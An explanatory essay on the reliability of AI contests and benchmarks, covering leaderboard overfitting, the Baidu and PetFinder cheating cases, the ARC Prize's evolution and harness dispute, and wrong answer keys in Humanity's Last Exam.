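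Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest through the Ladder, and the top ten changed by only a few places. This was the only real contest they tested, and it had shown little overfitting, so it tested the Ladder's side effects more than its protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* later reported a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. The simplest form of the Ladder also relies on each team having one account. A team with thirty accounts would get thirty separate ladders, unless the organiser used Blum and Hardt's alternative, which keeps one ladder for each place in the ranking.

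### Baidu's thirty accounts

Shortly after Blum and Hardt's paper appeared, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu was caught using at least 30 accounts to exceed the submission limit of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which programs sorted 100,000 photographs into 1,000 categories. Outside the yearly contest, researchers could submit results to the challenge's test server twice a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that the team had made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March.

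On 11 May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The organisers noticed the irregular activity three days later. They ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Baidu first apologised for a mistake. It then held an inquiry, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him.

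The dismissed leader, Ren Wu, denied cheating. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he argued that the server's notice, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", applied to individuals. His paper had five authors, so by his count they could have made about 260 submissions. The wording was ambiguous, but even on his reading five people needed only five accounts, not thirty, and he admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten submissions in a week.

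The benefit of the extra submissions is hard to measure. With an error rate near 4.6% on 100,000 images, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems with independent errors, the luckiest would have beaten the average by about 0.18 points, most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Variants of one system make many of the same errors, so luck alone probably gave Baidu less than that. But ImageNet pointed out that the team could also use the test results to choose which methods to develop next. The server did not hold back a second part of the test set, so Baidu published the same scores its engineers had used to guide their work.

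### Stolen answers in the PetFinder contest

A private test set protects a contest only if entrants can't find the answers elsewhere. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest from December 2018 to March 2019 in which programs predicted how quickly animals would be adopted. About 2,000 teams competed for prizes worth 100,000 Malaysian ringgit, according to PetFinder.my (2019). A team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000 with a score of 0.912 out of 1.

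Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how the fraud came out nine months later. Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian student who had finished sixth, volunteered to help PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use and found encoded test answers in BestPetting's code. The team had probably collected them from PetFinder.my's website or from Kaggle. It hid the decoding inside many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict", and left some of the stolen answers unused so that its score wouldn't be perfect.

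Minixhofer calculated that the program would have scored about 0.428 without the stolen answers, which would have put it around 100th. Vice also reports that the program used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten, which is hard to reconcile with its actual score of 0.912. Correcting a tenth of the predictions should remove roughly a tenth of the error and raise the score only to about 0.48, which suggests that the program used most of the stolen answers.

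Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a member who held its top rank of Grandmaster and whom it considered the main culprit. His employer, the software company H2O.ai, parted ways with him. Pleskov apologised, said he would return the prize money, and wrote that he had done it for Kaggle's ranking points rather than the money. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require winners to publish their code. The rules already called for open-source solutions, but he thought this only set the licence and did not require anyone to make the code public.

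### Little overfitting in 120 contests

The PetFinder fraud involved no adaptive overfitting, and ImageNet's organizers could not measure how much of it had occurred in Baidu's results. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for it among ordinary entrants by comparing the public and private scores that Kaggle releases after each contest. Entrants who had fitted their programs to the public part of the test set should have better public scores than private ones.

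"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" covered 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, starting with the 34 scored by accuracy. It compared each submission's public score with its private score, then repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Finally, it calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the test items were randomly divided again and the submission's total number of errors stayed the same.

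In almost every contest, improvements in public scores came with equal improvements in private scores. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items, and its submissions' public and private scores were nearly equal. By the formula above, one attacker making that many random submissions on binary labels could have gained about 12 percentage points. Roelofs and colleagues found gaps of about one point between the two scores among the top submissions in two of the four busiest contests, but in one of those two, the private scores were higher.

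However, large gaps were more common than random division would produce, especially among the top submissions. An entrant's first submission, made before any feedback, usually came closest to the chance pattern, so some overfitting probably occurred. With test sets this large, though, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the calculation ignores that similar programs tend to produce similar gaps.

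Five of the accuracy contests had much larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to faulty test sets. Three had a public or private part of about 200 items or fewer. One had about 4,000 items, but they were recorded from only seven people, so its effective size was far smaller. In the worst of the five, the organisers had not divided the items at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to guard against adaptive overfitting.

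*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found similar evidence when it tested existing programs on newly collected photographs. The recent gains did not shrink on the new test, as they should have if they had come from years of tuning to the old one. But *MLE-bench* (2024), which turned Kaggle contests into a test for coding agents, found that entries sometimes overfit Kaggle's public leaderboards, so it graded the agents against the private ones.

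### Why practice was milder than the theory

Blum and Hardt's attack is a worst case, in which every submission is designed only to extract information about the labels. Most entrants submit programs they hope are better, and the private ranking gives them a reason to care whether the improvement is real. They can also test a change on their own training data before submitting it. Many use the same software and methods, so their submissions make similar predictions, and a new score reveals less about the labels than the score of an unrelated submission would.

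The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives this similarity as one of two main explanations. The other is that researchers usually publish a new program only if it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt had made much the same point when they noted that an entrant who uses the score only to check for a clear improvement is in effect applying the Ladder voluntarily. Test sets with many categories are also harder to overfit, according to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). With 1,000 categories, a random guess is nearly always wrong, and learning that it was wrong rules out just one possibility.

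Roelofs and colleagues also questioned whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't settle that, because Kaggle restricted submissions throughout, and the results may have been reliable partly because of those limits. Their method would miss a fraud like BestPetting's, since stolen answers can raise the public and private scores by the same amount.

### The argument for contests as the best standard

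A group at Kaggle builds on these findings in a position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). The group was deeply surprised by how little harm reusing test sets had done, and now considers contamination, the leakage of test material, the more serious problem. Generative models, which produce text, images or code, learn from huge datasets that may include published benchmarks. Developers often can't rule this out, and outsiders are even less able to.

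The Kaggle group argue that contest organisers are better prepared for this than most researchers, because they have spent years defending against entrants who want to cheat and have learned to withhold answers and look for leaks before launch. An organiser can also write new tasks for each contest, as in the ARC Prize and AI Mathematical Olympiad contests on Kaggle, and test every entry on them before the answers spread. A laboratory that reports its own model's score on an old public benchmark offers none of these protections.

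This is a strong argument for fresh hidden tests but a weaker one for contests, which the group's employer sells. An independent institute could write new questions and run models on them without offering a prize. The evidence on overfitting comes from classification contests with fixed labels. A generative model's essay or program may have many acceptable forms, and keeping the task secret does not improve its grader.

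Contests also go out of date once the organiser publishes the tasks, because models released even a month later may have trained on them and so need a new test. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so cutting off internet access to prevent leaks excludes them. If the organiser allows access, it has to send the hidden questions to the companies being tested.

### Stanford's contest in predicting AI results

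A contest at Stanford University that opened on 1 September 2026 has faced the same conflict. Entrants write a program that estimates the probability that an AI system answered a question correctly. According to Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, the program receives the text of the question and a description of the system, including its harness. The organisers run the program on questions that are not in the training data, using recorded answers that they have never released.

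Entrants' programs are graded with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the system's answer is correct, and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong, and a program that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. An entrant can't expect to gain by exaggerating, because the average score is lowest when the program predicts the true probability.

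The organisers score each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded answers. This makes the coin-toss attack much less useful, since entrants can learn little about the answers in one draw from their score on another. It also makes scores depend partly on luck. If a program always predicts 0.7 and the systems are right 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.006 over 1,000 answers. The organisers also compute separate scores for each AI system, which vary more because they use fewer answers.

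Several other rules would have helped in the earlier cases. Teams must register by email and list every member's name and accounts, and nobody may join two teams, which makes it harder to collect thirty accounts. The organisers will read the top entries' code before confirming the ranking, and the top ten teams must publish their code. The rules also forbid any attempt to recover the hidden labels.

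The sandbox that runs the programs blocks most internet traffic, but programs may call models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek using the entrant's own account. This allows much stronger predictions, but it could also leak the hidden questions, because a program might send them to a model and the entrant might later be able to read them in the account's records. The questions alone would not reveal which systems had answered them correctly, but the entrant could estimate this by running some of the same systems on them. Submissions remain open until 30 November 2026, and the organisers plan to begin their review the next day, so as of early October the contest has no final ranking.

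## The ARC Prize and the success of brute-force search

Hiding the test answers stops entrants from copying them, but an entrant may still solve the tasks by a method the designer did not want to reward. This happened with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he wanted ARC to measure this. Developers can train a system in advance for most tests, so he gave every ARC puzzle its own rule. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children acquire before about the age of four, such as simple counting and the fact that objects persist. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to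 a new input, and is allowed two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024).

Here is a small puzzle in the same style. A 0 is an empty cell, and the other digits stand for colours.

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test

0 0 0 0               0 6 0 0               0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0  ->  0 3      6 6 0 0  ->  6 0      0 0 1 1  ->  ?
0 3 3 0      3 3      0 0 0 0      6 6      0 0 1 0
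0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0               0 0 1 0
```

In the first demonstration, the shape could have been cut out and then either mirrored left to right or rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The second demonstration fits only the mirror rule, so the answer to the test is a grid with the three rows 1 1, 0 1 and 0 1.

### The 2020 contest

Kaggle hosted the first ARC contest in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes and a hidden test set of 100 puzzles. The winner was Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber. His program contained 142 hand-written operations, each of which turned one grid into another, according to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024). In outline, it worked like this:

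1. Apply every operation to the demonstration inputs.
2. Apply every operation again to the grids that result, and keep going for a few rounds.
3. Compare the results with the demonstration outputs.
4. When a chain of operations reproduces the outputs, run the same chain on the test input and submit what comes out.

On the puzzle above, such a program would reject "crop, then rotate" at the second demonstration and accept "crop, then mirror". It can find the mirror rule without any built-in preference for it, because it tries every chain. The number of chains limits how long a solution it can search for. With 142 operations, there are 20,164 chains of two steps, about 2.9 million of three and about 407 million of four. The program can therefore solve only puzzles with short solutions, and the programmer must already have written the operations they need.

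Wind's program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while no entry based on deep learning got above 1%. The runner-up's program also used search. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes that program as having 50 hand-written operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the more promising chains of operations.

The organisers later pooled all the 2020 entries and found that 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one team, nearly always by some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues took this as evidence of a flaw in the test. A search program learns nothing from one puzzle that helps it with the next, and its knowledge of grids comes from its programmer. If such a program can solve half the puzzles, half the score reveals little about the ability to learn.

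They also wrote that brute-force search could have scored 49% as early as 2020. That claim is too strong, because 49% is the share of puzzles that at least one of some 900 teams solved, much like the "any of 100 attempts" figure in AIMO 3. A single entry could submit only a few answers per puzzle, and nobody could have known in advance which team had the right one. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what one program could have scored, though it is a good measure of how exposed the test was.

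A second weakness was that four ARC contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden puzzles for their running leaderboards, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. This could have allowed adaptive overfitting, but that probably contributed little to Wind's result. His program later scored 17% on a separate set of 100 puzzles that the organisers introduced in 2024, and a three-point difference between two sets of that size could easily be due to chance.

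### A million dollars for a better method

By the start of 2024, the best score had risen to only 33%. Chollet and Mike Knoop then founded the ARC Prize Foundation and offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Each entry in the 2024 contest could run for up to 12 hours on one P100, an older data-centre processor, with no internet access.

Nobody reached 85%. The team MindsAI scored highest, at 55.5%, but could not win because it chose not to publish its program. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains a language model on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering it. Each puzzle has only a few demonstrations, so the ARChitects' program also made altered copies of them to train on. It then ranked answers higher if they stayed the same when the puzzle was altered. Brute-force search had also improved, and an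 entry by Agnis Liukis used it to reach 40% and take third place.

A second leaderboard allowed entries to spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about 1,000 times the budget on Kaggle. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% there by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the demonstrations. This is still search, though a language model proposes the candidate programs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same method would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score now had to be attributed to a method together with its computing budget.

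OpenAI's results supported this. Shortly after the contest, a preview of its o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

### ARC-AGI-2: removing what search could solve

For the second version, released in March 2025, the organisers removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that any entry had solved in the 2020 contest, according to ARC Prize's list of changes. They also wrote harder puzzles that combined several rules or made each step depend on the one before, so that solutions needed more steps.

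Only two people had tested the original hidden puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 members of the public tested the new candidate puzzles in supervised 90-minute sessions. They earned $115 to $150 each, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The organisers kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, and balanced the sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.

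The selection rule guaranteed that the organisers could say people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. That figure doesn't describe a typical person, since people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted on the selected puzzles.

Wind's program fell from 17% on the first version to 1.6% on the second, or about two puzzles out of 120. The other systems fell too. The ARChitects' program went from 56% to 2.5%, and a released version of o3 went from 53% to 3%, so the drop in Wind's score does not prove that the redesign exposed brute force. The organisers treat any score below 5% as noise.

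The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won it as NVARC with a score of 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. They trained a small language model on artificial puzzles, more than 100,000 according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and added test-time training in the style of the ARChitects. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, using a model that repeatedly revised the uncertain parts of its answer, and MindsAI came third with 12.6%.

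A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The hidden puzzles stay secret, but the model has practised on so many similar ones that little about them is new. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, suspect that this happened with the leading commercial models, deliberately or not. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues could not say how much that had raised its score.

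### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, says that ten people tried each game and that the organisers considered only games that at least two of the ten completed.

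Search had also won a preview contest in 2025. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by training a network to predict which actions would change the image and using those predictions to guide its exploration. For the final games, the organisers played millions of random moves and accepted a level only if random play solved it in no more than about 1 in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with the introductory levels.

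The scoring also penalises trial and error. If a typical person who completed a level used h actions and the AI system used a, the score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that uses twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the system completed. Finishing the first three of five levels therefore earns at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. To save money, the organisers stop a run at five times the person's number of actions, where a completed level would score 4%.

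At first h was the action count of the second-best tester, and the cap was 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that both changed in April, three weeks after launch. The leading models scored below 1% both before and after the change.

The formula counts moves in the game but not computation, so a system that can write a program imitating the game can search for a solution inside its own copy without lowering its score. *Schema* (2026) describes a harness built on this idea, in which a model writes programs to represent the rules it discovers. Brute-force search is therefore still possible, but only after the system has learned enough about the game to simulate it.

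ARC Prize's 2026 contest is still open, with results due on 4 December. Entries have no internet access, and the prize for scoring 100% on the games is $700,000. ARC Prize announced that Tufa Labs led at the first interim deadline, on 30 June, with "The Duck", a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The second interim deadline passed on 30 September.

### The harness dispute

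A harness can contain much of the strategy. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers at Duke University built while studying a few public games. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% either way. The foundation decided to give every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt and no special tools, because it wanted to measure the models rather than the people who had prepared them for the games.

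OpenAI objected to the official set-up in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the set-up made OpenAI's model lose earlier context. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures.

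OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the higher score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two were not comparable because Opus 5 was tested on the hidden games, which are harder.

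Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point in his reply, according to The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but thought it fair to use general settings available to any customer. Companies would then be tested under different conditions, which he thought acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

The dispute returned in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The Provider Adapter harness uses the two features OpenAI had asked for. Results on the hidden games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, depended on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies:

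| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

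With the Provider Adapter, even the lowest setting beat the best Standard result by 34 points. The model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of that gain probably came from how the harness handled the conversation history.

OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on the benchmark. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on that score. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had passed human parity by the benchmark's measure. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra had used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. But the foundation declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

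News coverage, including TNW's launch report, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol earned its score on the minimal official set-up, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% was also the best of six results, but this matters less because the other five were within about three points of it.

The main argument for using the 62.7% figure is that it lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The notes are also readable, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from the testers.

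The argument for 99.9% is that customers can use the same two features, and neither contains advice about the games. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so a model that keeps its own reasoning is closer to their situation than one that relies on notes. Running Astra this way also cost less. 99.9% seems the better figure for judging what Astra can do, but it doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of a rival tested only on the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

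### Did search win the contest or expose it?

This history can be seen as showing that search and test-specific engineering are skills like any other. The rules allowed them, and choosing 142 operations that solve a fifth of a set of unseen puzzles takes insight. Methods built for a test can also prove useful elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-3* expects the best harness ideas to be built into models eventually, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. This is the practice of asking a model to reason in steps, which OpenAI later built into its o1 model.

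The other reading is that the test did not measure what it was meant to, because the insight came from the programmer. Wind took this view of his own entry: "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." A recent result, achieved without brute-force search, also indicates that a high score on the first version of the test does not require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which the company trained on ARC data alone. By the company's account, it solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

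The second reading is stronger as an account of what ARC-AGI-1 measured, but the sharp drop in the score of Wind's program on ARC-AGI-2 is weak support for it, because the scores of the ARChitects' program and o3 also fell sharply, and the foundation had welcomed both as progress. Later commercial models scored higher, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro reaching 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by late 2025, but they may have been trained on similar puzzles.

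Letting the designers decide afterwards which successes count is also risky, since they could call any winning method a flaw. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, a standard that no single benchmark can satisfy. For ARC-AGI-3, however, the foundation defined a win in advance as human-level action efficiency on unseen games. When Astra reached that level with the Provider Adapter, the foundation acknowledged it and began work on a different kind of test.

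## Prizes for questions and tasks that AI systems fail

To build ARC-AGI-2, the organisers threw out every puzzle that any program had solved in the 2020 contest. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applied a similar filter to questions written by the public, and paid people for those that leading AI models got wrong. An entrant's question can pass this kind of filter because the models lack the knowledge to answer it, or because the question is faulty.

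### Collecting the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI wanted a harder successor to tests such as MMLU, on which the best models already scored above 90%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected the questions. A $500,000 fund paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. The paper appeared in Nature in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

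Each question had to have a short answer or at least five answer choices, so that a program could mark it. The contributor also supplied an explanation and the answer key, the answer the grader counts as correct. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in a hummingbird.

Before anyone could submit a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it. Two other versions of o1 also tried the questions without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. After two rounds of review, 2,500 questions made up the public exam. The organisers keep a separate private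 set to detect models fitted to the public one.

The reviewers judged whether each question suited the exam, but they did not have to check its solution if that would take more than five minutes. Most questions were meant to require graduate-level expertise, so many solutions probably went unchecked.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the first scores were low partly by design. The filter also affects comparisons between models. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini scored 13.4%, but of the two, only o1 had been used to filter the questions. The filter had removed questions that o1 could answer but kept any that only o3-mini could answer.

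### Why the filter keeps wrong answer keys

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key and appears to have failed. The exam then has 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions.

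In general, if e is the share of submissions with a wrong key and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

W = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Better models make the problem worse. If they solve 95% of the sound questions, W rises to 51%.

The formula assumes that when the answer key is wrong, no model gives the same wrong answer. This is roughly right if the error is a slip in a long calculation, which a model is unlikely to repeat, but less accurate for common misconceptions or multiple-choice questions. If the models matched one wrong key in ten, the 21% would fall to 19%. The formula also assumes that later review removes sound and faulty questions at the same rate. If reviewers caught half the wrong keys and rejected nothing else, the share would fall from 21% to 12%.

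The 5% and 80% are invented, but HLE's records suggest a filter of similar strength. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter, or 19%, compared with 24% in the example. At that rate, wrong answer keys in only 3% of attempts would be enough to make up 16% of those that passed. This estimate is rough because an author could edit a question that a model had solved and try again, so one question could account for several attempts. Each edit could also introduce a mistake.

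Bad formatting, like a wrong answer key, could help a question through. The organisers told reviewers that models often answered correctly once someone had tidied up the mathematical notation. They also warned that the automatic check sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong, which would let an easy question pass as a hard one.

The prizes also rewarded trick questions. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, the forum user Metacelsus complained of "gotchas" and cited a question that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. Contributors could profit without being dishonest, since an honest mistake passed the filter as easily as a deliberate one, and the audits of HLE checked for errors rather than intent.

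### Three estimates of the error rate

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. Its agent Crow looked for published evidence on each answer, and independent experts also assessed the questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

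Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Before release, they had already run two audits of 300 questions each, in which experts reviewed the questions and the authors could answer objections. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with the kinds of faults it had found. From the second, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, with a range of about 11% to 19% by the standard error formula for a sample of 300. In response to FutureHouse, they also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%.

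Much of the gap between 18% and 30% seems to come from the procedure. When the organisers counted a question as disputed if a single reviewer dissented, their own figure rose from 18% to 25%. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the question, and that some answers rest on contributors' own laboratory experience and can't be found in print. The first argument is good, but the second is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise that answers are "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor can confirm an answer, a model that disagrees may well be right.

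The most thorough check came in February 2026 from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those the exam ranks. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. If a faulty question seemed repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction and the internal experts settled on a version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because nobody involved had the expertise to decide.

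These figures do not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong, because the revised group includes questions where only the explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect anyone's score. But many answer keys were plainly wrong. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. It asked how often the main model would accept the proposals if both models were identical. The correct answer is "always", but the key said "less than always" because its author had confused the theory with small rounding differences in the hardware.

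### Scores before and after correction

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions, averaging five attempts per question. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer key they had changed.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
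| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The table also gives a rough count of the scoring errors. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The scores of four of the other six models give the same figure, while DeepSeek-V3.2's give 29% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's give 24%. Qwen's original scores match Claude Opus 4.5's in both columns, which may be a copying error.

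Every model did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them and about 40% on the rest. The selection effect predicts this result, since many of these questions were never especially hard and had entered the exam because their keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that some new keys may lean towards the answers models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues also used models to suggest and check repairs.

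The corrections raised the scores of all seven models by between 8 and 12 points but did not change their order. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The faulty exam had therefore ranked the models correctly but understated how much they could do. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro was almost 10 points short of that on the original exam, but within 2 points on the corrected one.

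The results on models' confidence were misleading too. Models taking HLE also state how sure they are of each answer, and Phan and colleagues took the large mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a sign that models make things up. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures this mismatch, fell from 63 to 28 after correction, because the model had often been right when it was confident.

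Wrong answer keys lower a model's score more as the model improves. When GPT-4o scored 2.7%, it would have failed most of the faulty questions anyway. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every true answer will score about 85%. A score well above that ought to worry the organisers, because a model is more likely to match wrong keys from a leaked copy of the answers than from knowing the subject. Coding benchmarks can have the opposite fault, where incomplete tests accept programs that don't work.

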